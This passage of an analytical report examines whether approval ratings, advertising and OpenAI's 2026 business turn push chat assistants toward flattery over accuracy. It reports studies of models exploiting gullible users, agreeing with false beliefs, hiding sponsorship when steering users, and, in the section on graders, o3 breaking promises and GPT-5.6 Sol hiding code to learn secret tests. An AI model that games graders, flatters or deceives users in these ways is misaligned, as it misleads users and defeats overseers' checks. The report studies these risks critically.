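The main weakness is that Williams and Carroll designed the vulnerable users to reward harmful answers. They also gave the model background notes implying that those users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to exploit such users if they exist and it can recognize them, but it doesn't show how common they are.

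The result is partly reassuring for Ana, because approval from people like Ben needn't make her answers worse if the assistant can tell the two of them apart. But Ana and Ben typed the same words, so the assistant would need some other clue to give the flattering answer only to Ben. If it finds one, Ben could get worse advice that hardly shows up in the averages.

### Warmth can spread to the facts

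A company can also make an assistant friendlier without rewarding approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether this change of style affects accuracy.

They rewrote 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer, while aiming to keep the content the same. They then trained five models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) to imitate the rewritten replies. This training used no reward signal, so the study tests link 4 but not link 3.

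The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on all four sets of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions:

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
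| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down asks whether the Earth is flat and adds that they think it is. The original model answers that it's a sphere, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees that it's flat.

Several checks suggest that warmth itself was responsible:

- When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, error rates changed by anything from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. So training on this set of conversations didn't by itself make the models less accurate.
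- The warm models gave shorter replies, but allowing for length reduced the average gap only from 7.4 points to 7.0.
- Four of the five models did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on general knowledge, so part of its decline may be a loss of ability.
- Simply instructing a model to be warm had similar effects, but they were smaller and less consistent.

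Ibrahim and colleagues give the best evidence that a friendly style can affect answers to factual questions. But they defined warmth to include "validating language" along with empathy and an informal tone. A model that learns to validate people may agree with their mistakes for that reason alone, so the results don't show that every kind of friendliness makes a model less accurate. Companies may also use more sophisticated training than imitation, and users may rarely express sadness and a false belief in the same question.

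### Changing what the reward measures

If people rate an assistant only after they know how its advice turned out, misleading them no longer earns it higher ratings. *RLHS* tested this idea in the same simulated shop. After the simulated customer decided what to buy, a language model simulated the outcome, such as a television arriving without the required resolution. The customer then rated the assistant.

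An immediate rating reflects what the customer expects to get from the purchase, and the assistant can raise those expectations by exaggerating. The new rating is based on what the customer got in the simulation, which doesn't use the assistant's claims about the product, so exaggerating doesn't improve the rating.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8b. Shoppers could ask about the feature and the price before deciding, and they rated the assistant before and after learning whether their product met the requirement.

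| Average result | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A decision scores −1 if the shopper buys a product that lacks the feature and 0 if the shopper buys nothing. If the product has the feature, the score is the price of the cheapest product with that feature divided by the price paid. An average score below zero means that shoppers would have done better to buy nothing.

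People rated the two assistants about equally right after the chat, so the more honest one lost almost no approval. This is evidence against a fixed trade-off between pleasing people and informing them. It is also a problem for any company that relies on immediate ratings to tell such assistants apart.

The method needs a simulation that gets the outcome roughly right. This is easy when the question is whether a television has 8K resolution, but much harder when the simulation has to cover a year of Ana's café. A simulation that was too optimistic about the rent would reward the wrong advice.

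A company can also reward correct answers directly, but it has to decide what to do about "I don't know." Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, gave a model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for admitting uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

The expected score for answering is above zero only when *p* is more than 50%, so the model does best by answering when it is more likely right than wrong and saying "I don't know" otherwise. If "I don't know" also scored −1, guessing would never score worse than admitting uncertainty.

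They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on factual questions. The table shows how Llama did when it also had documents from a search.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| +1 if correct, −1 otherwise | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| +1 if correct, 0 if unsure, −1 if wrong | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than half while increasing correct ones. On a separate mathematics test, the same training reduced wrong answers from 16.3% to 12.7%. When the models had no documents to consult, however, Qwen's share of correct answers fell from 30.6% to 24.9%, although its wrong answers fell much further, from 48.1% to 8.7%.

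Wei and colleagues also trained models on preferences between answers, and this didn't always make the models less accurate. Averaged over four sets of questions, preference training raised Llama's share of correct answers from 37.7% to 42.9% when the model had documents, but lowered it from 32.1% to 20.7% without them.

*TruthRL*'s main weakness as an answer to crowding out is that its experiment left out user approval. It used questions with known answers and didn't test whether people would like an assistant that said "I don't know" to a quarter of their questions. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. Whether either approach would preserve both qualities is still unknown.

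### From small models to deployed assistants

These experiments show that training for approval can make a model less truthful, but the effect is probably smaller in deployed assistants. The largest effect, in the simulated shop, came from a model trained only to satisfy customers, whereas a company like OpenAI also rewards correctness and other qualities.

*TruthRL*'s reward can show how the mixture matters. Suppose that users prefer a definite answer to "I don't know," and that the company adds a bonus of *b* for any definite answer, right or wrong. Answering now pays when

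2*p* − 1 + *b* > 0, or *p* > (1 − *b*)/2.

| Approval bonus (*b*) | The model should answer when its chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 20% |

A small bonus leads to a few more bad guesses, and a large one cancels much of the reward for correctness. Similarly, in Meta's experiment with heart reactions, which involved real users and other reward signals, the helpfulness score fell further when hearts had more weight.

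The calculation assumes that users like right and wrong answers equally. If users can spot mistakes, as programmers often can, and penalize them, training for approval pushes the model toward accuracy. El and Zou similarly note that real people can use outside knowledge to reject made-up claims, while the simulated audience in their study saw only the messages.

Still, real users may be just as gullible as simulated ones. The shoppers who used the misleading assistant rated it well until they learned the outcome, and Cheng and colleagues found that people rate flattering replies slightly higher. The simulations are probably most realistic for questions like Ana's, where the user can't check the answer at the time.

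Larger models know more, so they should have to guess less often. That would help with the errors *TruthRL* targets, but not necessarily with those in the shop, where the assistant often had the right information and didn't pass it on. In Ibrahim and colleagues' tests, warmth training reduced GPT-4o's accuracy, but much less than Qwen-32b's. All of these models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may respond differently.

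An AI company could settle much of this by training a current model twice, once with user signals at their usual weight and once without them. It could then compare the two models on questions where people tend to hope for a particular answer, and follow up with some users after they have acted on their advice. Meta has published the closest experiment, but it reported a helpfulness score instead of accuracy.

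## Advertising in ChatGPT

Subscriptions give OpenAI little reason to prolong conversations, but advertising could change that. Longer and more frequent visits from free users give OpenAI more chances to show ads, which could bring in more money, as it does for social media companies.

In October 2025, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, of whom a reported 35 million, or about 4%, paid for the Plus or Pro plans, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. Sam Altman had called advertising a last resort in 2024, but OpenAI burned through about $8 billion in cash in 2025, as Olson (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook*.

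OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026. It shows them only to adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. By the end of August, ads were bringing in $1 billion a year at an annualized rate, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October the company had over 100,000 advertisers and showed ads in 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

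Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said ChatGPT's annualized ad revenue was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Annualized revenue is recent revenue scaled up to 12 months. Shops advertise heavily around Cyber Monday, so the $3 billion rate may not last, and it is not what OpenAI earned from ads in 2026. Even a full year at that rate would be less than a tenth of the roughly $35 billion in total revenue that OpenAI projects for 2026. The rest comes from subscriptions, business customers and developers.

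### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

Ads appear below the answer and are labelled as sponsored. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to before, so someone researching recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that infers the user's intent over several messages and runs an auction among advertisers.

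Many ChatGPT answers carry no ads. SE Ranking, a search-marketing company, tried 50,000 prompts and found ads on about a quarter of commercial queries (Kitson, 2026, *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*). OpenAI said at launch that it would not place ads near the topics of health, mental health or politics.

At first, advertisers paid each time ChatGPT showed their ad. In May, OpenAI began letting them pay only when someone clicked (OpenAI, *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). By late August, most campaigns either used per-click pricing or aimed for a result such as a purchase. Ad revenue therefore depends less on how long a conversation lasts than on whether the user is about to buy something.

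Suppose Ben chats for an hour about his nerves before opening day, while Ana asks a few questions about which card reader to buy for her café. The table assumes that OpenAI earns $1.72 per click, the price one advertiser paid according to *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026). The other numbers are invented.

| Conversation | Messages | Ads shown | Chance of a click on each ad | Expected revenue |
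|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's nerves | 30 | 1 | 0.5% | $0.009 |
| Ana's card reader | 5 | 2 | 4% | $0.14 |

Ana's conversation earns 16 times as much as Ben's with a sixth of the messages. OpenAI may well lose money on Ben's after paying for the computing. Rijo reports that about three-quarters of requests on the free plan are unrelated to work, but many of them are practical questions like Ana's.

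Ben's chats could still be indirectly valuable to OpenAI. If he gets used to opening ChatGPT every evening, he is more likely to ask it about card readers when he needs one. Advertising therefore gives OpenAI a reason to keep people coming back, even for conversations that don't directly lead to a sale.

Advertising could also make encouragement more profitable than candor. Ana will need a card reader, an espresso machine and accounting software if ChatGPT encourages her to open her café, but not if it convinces her that the rent would put it out of business. The encouraging answer could therefore create a customer for advertisers without mentioning their products. There is no evidence that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to encourage users for this reason, but a rule that keeps advertisers' products out of answers wouldn't prevent it from doing so.

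### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the company's principles. Two of them bear most directly on whether ads could make answers worse:

- Answer independence. "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." OpenAI says it optimizes answers for what is most helpful and keeps ads separate from them.
- Long-term value. "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." OpenAI also says that it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

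OpenAI promises to keep conversations private from advertisers and to always offer a way to use ChatGPT without ads. Asad Awan, who leads its advertising business, told reporters that paid placements do not affect how the core model works, according to Quartz (2026).

These commitments are clear, but they leave two gaps. The principles don't mention training, though a promise to optimize answers for helpfulness presumably covers it. They also rule out optimizing for time spent but not for return visits, which reportedly helped the flattering April 2025 version of GPT-4o win its A/B test. Ads make each return visit worth more, which gives OpenAI more reason to launch a version like that one. It could launch one without letting any advertiser influence an answer.

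### The case against ads

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked on how OpenAI built and priced its models, resigned the day the test began, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She explained why in a New York Times essay, reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*.

Hitzig doesn't think ads are wrong in themselves, and she expected the first ones to follow OpenAI's principles. She worries that OpenAI is building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules." Facebook once promised its users control over their data and a vote on its policies, and those commitments eroded under pressure from advertising. She also argues that people have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs partly because they thought it had no hidden agenda, and that ads based on those conversations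 could manipulate people in ways nobody yet understands.

She cites reporting on daily active users and flattery as evidence that OpenAI already puts engagement first. The reporting is cause for concern, but it weakens the case against ads in particular, because OpenAI made GPT-4o more flattering before ChatGPT had ads.

OpenAI has so far kept its main advertising principles while expanding its advertising. In January, it planned to choose ads based on the current conversation. By late August, it could also draw on a user's wider ChatGPT history, depending on the country and the user's settings, and it was exploring "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. Ads that look less like separate boxes will be harder to keep apart from ChatGPT's answers.

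Outsiders also can't check whether training has biased ChatGPT's answers. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that labeling ads doesn't solve this, because users have no access to OpenAI's training data or methods.

Anthropic makes a similar case in *Claude is a space to think*, which promises to keep its assistant free of ads. If someone mentions sleeping badly, an assistant without ads can look for the most likely cause, but one that sells ads also has a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic adds that even ads shown separately from the assistant's answers would reward a company for time spent and return visits, although the most useful conversation may be short.

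Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this argument. It earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, so it gives up less by refusing ads than OpenAI would. PPC Land's *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot* describes a campaign Anthropic ran attacking ads in ChatGPT. None of this makes its reasoning wrong. But its promise not to run ads isn't permanent. Anthropic says only that it will be transparent about its reasons if it needs to "revisit this approach."

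### The case for ads

Answering free users' questions costs money, and OpenAI says ads let it offer them higher limits and better features. If the alternative is a weaker model or a handful of messages a day, advertising could give some people more reliable answers. Hitzig accepts that ads can help with access but proposes other ways to pay for it, such as a surcharge on businesses that use AI to replace workers. She would also accept ads if an independent body had binding power over how OpenAI used people's conversations.

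Advertising may also reward good answers. Advertisers want to reach people while they are deciding what to buy, and people won't ask ChatGPT which card reader to buy if they expect a sales pitch. Web search is an encouraging precedent, because search engines have long made money from people who are looking for something specific and will go elsewhere if they don't find it. But a search page shows several results that people can compare, while an assistant often gives a single recommendation and the reasons for it.

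OpenAI says its measures of trust have held up since it introduced ads. This is some reassurance, but people can also trust a chatbot that flatters or misleads them.

OpenAI may also come under pressure to make its ads more persuasive. Rijo reports that a visit from a ChatGPT ad earns shops $0.89 on average, compared with $2.45 from a Google search ad. A shop that paid $1.72 for a visit from a ChatGPT ad would lose money. Some advertisers do much better, and OpenAI cites one whose sales were three times what it spent. If most don't, OpenAI will have to lower its prices or find ads that work better.

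### What happens when a model has something to sell

Several experiments show what could happen if OpenAI's barriers failed. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as travel agents for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to favor those airlines but didn't require them to. Each model chose between a sponsored flight and a similar one at roughly half the price.

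Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%). Claude's rate was low, but when a user asked for a particular airline and Claude suggested a sponsored one instead, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time.

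*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa et al., 2026) repeated the test on 12 models, ten of them new to it, and found a simple defense. When users first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on ten open models, and from 53% to zero on two older OpenAI models. This defense works only if the user thinks to ask, and it may not help when the sponsor's product could itself harm the user. When told to promote payday lenders, the two OpenAI models mentioned one to a user in financial trouble in all 200 trials.

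*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether this kind of steering works on people. The researchers asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book using either a search page or a chatbot. They promoted a random fifth of the books, so someone choosing blindly would pick a promoted book about 20% of the time. The last column shows how accurately people identified the promoted books, scoring anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

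| How people shopped | Chose a promoted book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listing promoted books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listing them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placing promoted books first made little difference to how often people chose them, whether they used search or chat. This is good news for ChatGPT's current ads, which sit outside the answer. When the chatbot tried to persuade people to choose promoted books, the rate nearly tripled, and labels didn't significantly reduce it.

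The chatbots rarely made things up. The habits most closely linked to success were adding caveats about the other books and describing them without enthusiasm, so a fact-checker could have found almost nothing to correct. The harm in this experiment was probably small, since people in every group were about equally likely to keep their book instead of taking a dollar, but a bad choice of loan or lease would cost much more.

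In all three experiments, the model had instructions to sell, which OpenAI says it doesn't give. Shryock (2026) reports in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* on a *Lancet Digital Health* study of a subtler risk. Researchers at Mount Sinai gave 12 models 33 medical cases, either alone or directly after a labeled drug ad, and didn't instruct them to promote anything. The ad raised the share of answers choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. Most of the shift was between suitable treatments, and the ads didn't clearly lead models to recommend worse ones. When the models explained their choices in their own words, they mentioned the ad only 29.9% of the time.

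If ChatGPT's answering model can read ads from earlier in a conversation, they could sway its answers. A label helps the user recognize an ad, but evidently doesn't stop the ad from swaying a model.

### Which links hold

The evidence for link 1 is weak, since advertising doesn't seem to make engagement-seeking use more profitable. Advertisers mostly want people who are deciding what to buy, and those people need correct answers.

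Link 2 is partly documented. Ads tie some of OpenAI's revenue to free users' activity, but more to their clicks and purchases than to the length of their visits. OpenAI does have an incentive to bring people back, but nobody outside the company knows how much it influences the company's decisions.

For link 3, the documented changes are the ads, targeting and ways to measure sales that OpenAI has added to the product around ChatGPT's answers. There is no public evidence that ad revenue or clicks affect how OpenAI trains ChatGPT or chooses between versions, and the company's principles suggest that they don't.

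Link 4 hasn't been tested in ChatGPT itself. The experiments show that sponsorship can distort a model's advice, and an assistant that favored a sponsor's card reader would be serving the advertiser rather than Ben. But if that happened in ChatGPT, it would count as crowding out in the sense used here only if OpenAI was adapting the assistant to engagement-seeking use.

Outside researchers could test part of this by sending the same questions to accounts with ads and accounts without them, since people on the free plan can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages. A consistent difference in the answers would suggest that ads were influencing them. If there were no difference, ads could still have affected training, because both sets of accounts would presumably be using the same model.

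## OpenAI's 2026 turn to coding and business customers

Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's revenue. *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (第一财经, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said in November 2026 that business customers bring in more than half of its revenue. A business that pays for working code soon notices when the code fails. If OpenAI trains its models for the customers who pay it most, people who need correct answers should benefit, and entertainment should get less priority.

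This is the best argument against the worry about crowding out, and much of what OpenAI did in 2026 fits it. It is harder to tell whether the company also changed how it trains the model behind ordinary chats.

### What OpenAI cut in March 2026

In March, Fidji Simo told employees that OpenAI was "orienting aggressively" toward productive uses and pausing its "side quests" to focus on coding and business users, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*. A week later, the company announced that it would close Sora, a video-generation app that had gone viral after launching the previous September. It also ruled out video generation in ChatGPT and gave up on handling purchases there.

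That same week, OpenAI indefinitely postponed an "adult mode" that would have let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations. Sam Altman had announced it in October 2025 and planned to launch it that December.

The two products had different problems. Sora used a lot of computing power relative to its revenue, and it drew complaints about deepfakes and unauthorized videos of public figures. Closing it led Disney to drop a plan to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Neither Axios nor The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that people had lost interest in the app.

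The Next Web describes objections to adult mode and technical problems with building it. Advisers feared that users would form unhealthy attachments, and some employees couldn't see how the feature served the company's mission. Investors saw a risk to OpenAI's reputation for a "relatively small upside." The system for estimating users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time. Engineers also struggled to retrain models that had been trained to avoid sexual content. When the new training data included such content, the models produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out.

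OpenAI was also preparing to go public and losing ground to Anthropic, which focuses on coding and business. In April, Anthropic had more business customers than OpenAI for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

If OpenAI closed Sora mainly because computing power was scarce, it could launch something similar when chips are cheaper. If it shelved adult mode mainly because it couldn't check ages, it could revive the plan once age checks improve. Only the complaints about low revenue directly support the idea that entertainment loses out because it earns less.

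The cuts also had little effect on ChatGPT's answers. Ana would get the same reply to her question about her café whether or not a video app existed. Adult mode might have affected answers more, since it required new training, but OpenAI could have limited that training to a separate model.

### Who pays OpenAI and Anthropic

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, nearly 20% below its target. Advertising revenue, at an annual rate of $3 billion, is about 6% of that. If businesses account for at least half, consumer subscriptions account for at most about 44%.

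Anthropic's October IPO filing reports $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026. Usage-based sales made up 80% of that revenue (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). The rest came from subscriptions, and the filing shows no advertising revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*).

| Share of revenue | OpenAI, late 2026 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
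|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Over 50% | About 80% |
| Consumer subscriptions | At most about 44% | Probably under 20% |
| Advertising | About 6% | None |

The business share for Anthropic is PitchBook's (2026) estimate from June, before the filing. It matches the share of usage-based sales only by coincidence, since a business can pay a fixed subscription and an individual can pay by use. Both companies also sell access through a programming interface, or *API*, which lets developers build a model into their own software. The figures above include API revenue but don't show its share for either company.

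Anthropic earns this money with a much smaller audience. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* quotes a forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, against 36.6% for ChatGPT. Yet *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at about $17 billion and OpenAI's at $10 billion. Accounting explains part of the gap, because Anthropic counts all of its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. Even so, an AI company evidently doesn't need a huge audience to make money.

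Free users bring in far less revenue per person. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom 100 million pay for a subscription, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026). Advertising revenue of $3 billion comes to less than $3 a year for each of the other 1.1 billion, while a subscriber on the $8-a-month Go plan pays $96 a year.

In the earlier worked example, a company that judged its model by revenue would protect truth-seeking users once each was worth 15 times as much as an engagement-seeking user. A Go subscriber is worth more than 30 times as much as a free user. This comparison is only suggestive, because not all paying users are looking for correct answers. Paying users regained access to GPT-4o in August 2025, and many of them wanted it for its warmth.

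Business customers also differ in how much they spend. More than 1,900 of Anthropic's customers each spent at least $1 million in a year, but people on its Enterprise plan who don't write code spend an average of under $75 a month (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Anthropic therefore has a stronger financial reason to improve Claude's coding than its advice. A manager who asks Claude about a reorganization may want agreement as much as Ben does, and may wait just as long to find out whether the plan works.

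Charging by use could also tempt a company to make its model wordy, since longer answers cost the customer more, but business customers watch their bills. Axios reports that one company accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month, and an executive warns that businesses could switch to cheaper models. Anthropic promotes lower costs in its filing, claiming that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5.

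### Whether training followed the money

OpenAI can close an app or move staff without changing how it trains its main models. There is less public evidence about training, and some of it suggests that training has not changed sharply.

During the "code red" of December 2025, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had already said the company was trying to speed up improvement in "focus areas within the models" and to invest more in long, complex tasks for businesses, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*. He didn't say that chat would get less attention. The turn to business didn't stop OpenAI from adapting ChatGPT's default model to users' tastes in March and May 2026.

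OpenAI was already training heavily on code before the turn, including for o3, a reasoning model it released in April 2025. AI companies have reasons besides revenue to train for code. Software can check code automatically, which makes it convenient for reinforcement learning, and a model that writes good code can help build the next model. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's filing presents this kind of self-improvement as the core of its business plan. Coding ability may have led to business revenue at least as much as the reverse.

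An OpenAI study offers some evidence that businesses respond to better models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that requests to OpenAI's most advanced reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active business user between April and November, while all requests rose 1.4-fold. The researchers also compared 19 kinds of department and found that use of advanced models tended to grow faster in those where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval, a test of professional tasks.

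The correlation was weak, at 0.34. With 19 departments, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about 15% of the time. The study also looks at whether use follows capability, so it doesn't show that OpenAI chose what to train on because of revenue.

Anthropic's results suggest that a company can lose business when its model is weaker. Its quarterly growth slowed from 144% to about 47% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to a period when Claude was less impressive than its rivals. He also mentions problems with data retention and a possible seasonal dip. Price can win over businesses too. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI grew faster with the help of "aggressive price cuts."

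### A new metric in December

OpenAI stated its priorities most clearly on December 3, 2026, when Brockman wrote in a memo to staff that revenue would replace the number of users as the company's most important metric. He called weekly users a "proxy metric" that takes a second step to turn into revenue, and told staff to consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it.

The timing weakens the claim that OpenAI turned to coding and business customers in March. If the memo changed the main metric, OpenAI kept user numbers as its most important measure for more than eight months after it paused the side quests. Any effect of the new metric on training would be too recent to see.

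In the worked example, replacing user numbers with revenue is the change that can stop a company from releasing the more validating model. Brockman's version of revenue is "time-discounted," meaning that money expected later counts for less:

*R*₀ + *R*₁/(1 + *d*) + *R*₂/(1 + *d*)² + …

Here *R*ₜ is the revenue expected in year *t* and *d* is the yearly discount rate. This measure accounts for customers who will leave when they discover bad advice. But Brockman also told staff to plan most projects around six months instead of two years, which could leave those customers out.

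Suppose a more validating update would bring in $10 million over the next six months but lose $15 million one year from now, when people like Ana cancel after finding out what it didn't tell them. At a 10% discount rate, that loss is worth $13.6 million today, so the update isn't worth releasing. A team that looks only six months ahead would see only the $10 million gain.

Brockman also wrote in the memo that using computing power more efficiently would free more of it for work that brings in revenue, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*. That could mean training better models for businesses or serving more customers. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's most sustained investment will be in keeping its general reasoning models at the frontier, because it expects them to be the main basis of its revenue for the next two years. This report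 is fairly direct evidence that expected revenue guides what OpenAI trains, though it doesn't show how much weight users' clicks carry in training the chat model.

### Graders can be gamed too

An *automatic grader* is software that scores a model's work during training, for example by running tests on its code. Flattery doesn't raise the score, so a company that relies more on graders and less on users' clicks should remove one cause of sycophancy. But a model can learn to get high scores in ways that are bad for the user.

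*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether this happened to o3. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, studied versions of the model saved during a training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

A model that follows the grader and one that follows its users behave identically whenever the two want the same thing. The researchers therefore trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, to change what the model believed. One copy learned that the grader liked a certain behavior and that users, or OpenAI's leaders, wanted the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. They then calculated

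gap = (how often the model does it when the grader likes it) − (how often it does it when the grader dislikes it).

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader against the other party.

They began with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They measured the gap in log-odds so that they could combine choices that started from different rates without making changes near 0% or 100% look artificially small. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader. When the documents described conflicts between other parties, with no grader involved, the gap changed comparatively little.

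Another test examined honesty by giving the model a coding task it could finish only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

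The later version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it saw any documents. So most of the gap came from the other copy, which became honest once it believed honesty would score well. This is encouraging if a company can build a grader that rewards honesty, but less so if the model is honest only when it expects to be checked.

OpenAI never released these versions of o3, and the tests covered coding and a few honesty tasks, not personal advice. Højmark and colleagues say their results hold only for the kinds of task they tested. They also suggest the same model might reason about graders when it writes code and about pleasing the user in ordinary chat. If so, more training on code wouldn't stop the model from flattering users.

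Newer models show signs of the same problem. Højmark and colleagues cite METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The model hid code in its submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. GPT-5.6 Sol was also among the products that helped push business customers' share of OpenAI's revenue past half, according to Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*. Customers may catch such tricks in their own work, or the model may not try them there, but a model that cheats on tests can clearly still succeed commercially.

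Suppose Ana asks for a spreadsheet of her café's finances. A grader can check that the file opens and the totals add up, but it can't easily check whether an assumed 300 customers a day is realistic. A model could therefore get full marks for a tidy spreadsheet that makes the rent look affordable. That would be a failure of truth-seeking use but not crowding out, because nobody would have adapted the model to people who want entertainment or reassurance.

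### Do the gains reach people on the free plan?

Some of the gains from OpenAI's work for coders and businesses should reach ordinary ChatGPT users. OpenAI is investing in general reasoning models as well as tools for programmers, and a better general model can improve the smaller models it gives to everyone. Companies are also combining their work and chat products. Anthropic began merging Claude's chat app with Cowork, its agent for office work, in September 2026. OpenAI's investors like the idea of combining ChatGPT with coding tools in one "super app," according to The Next Web, although chat and coding could still run on different models within the same app.

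OpenAI's paying customers and free users often get different models. Business users are sending more of their questions to advanced reasoning models, while free users get a fast model unless they select a reasoning model. *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)* (Neely, 2026) reports that, according to the December memo, OpenAI will sometimes build new capabilities for people who can pay before it can offer them to everyone. The free and cheap plans will stay, but their users may have to wait for the new capabilities.

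Having to wait for a better model is a disadvantage of not paying, but it isn't crowding out. The danger for Ana is that separate models can be post-trained differently. Programmers could get a model shaped by tests of their code, while she gets one shaped by free users' thumbs-up clicks. Giving both models the same knowledge wouldn't guarantee that they were candid, since changing only the instructions greatly changed one model's truthfulness in Naveed and Fain's experiment.

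### How the turn affects the four links

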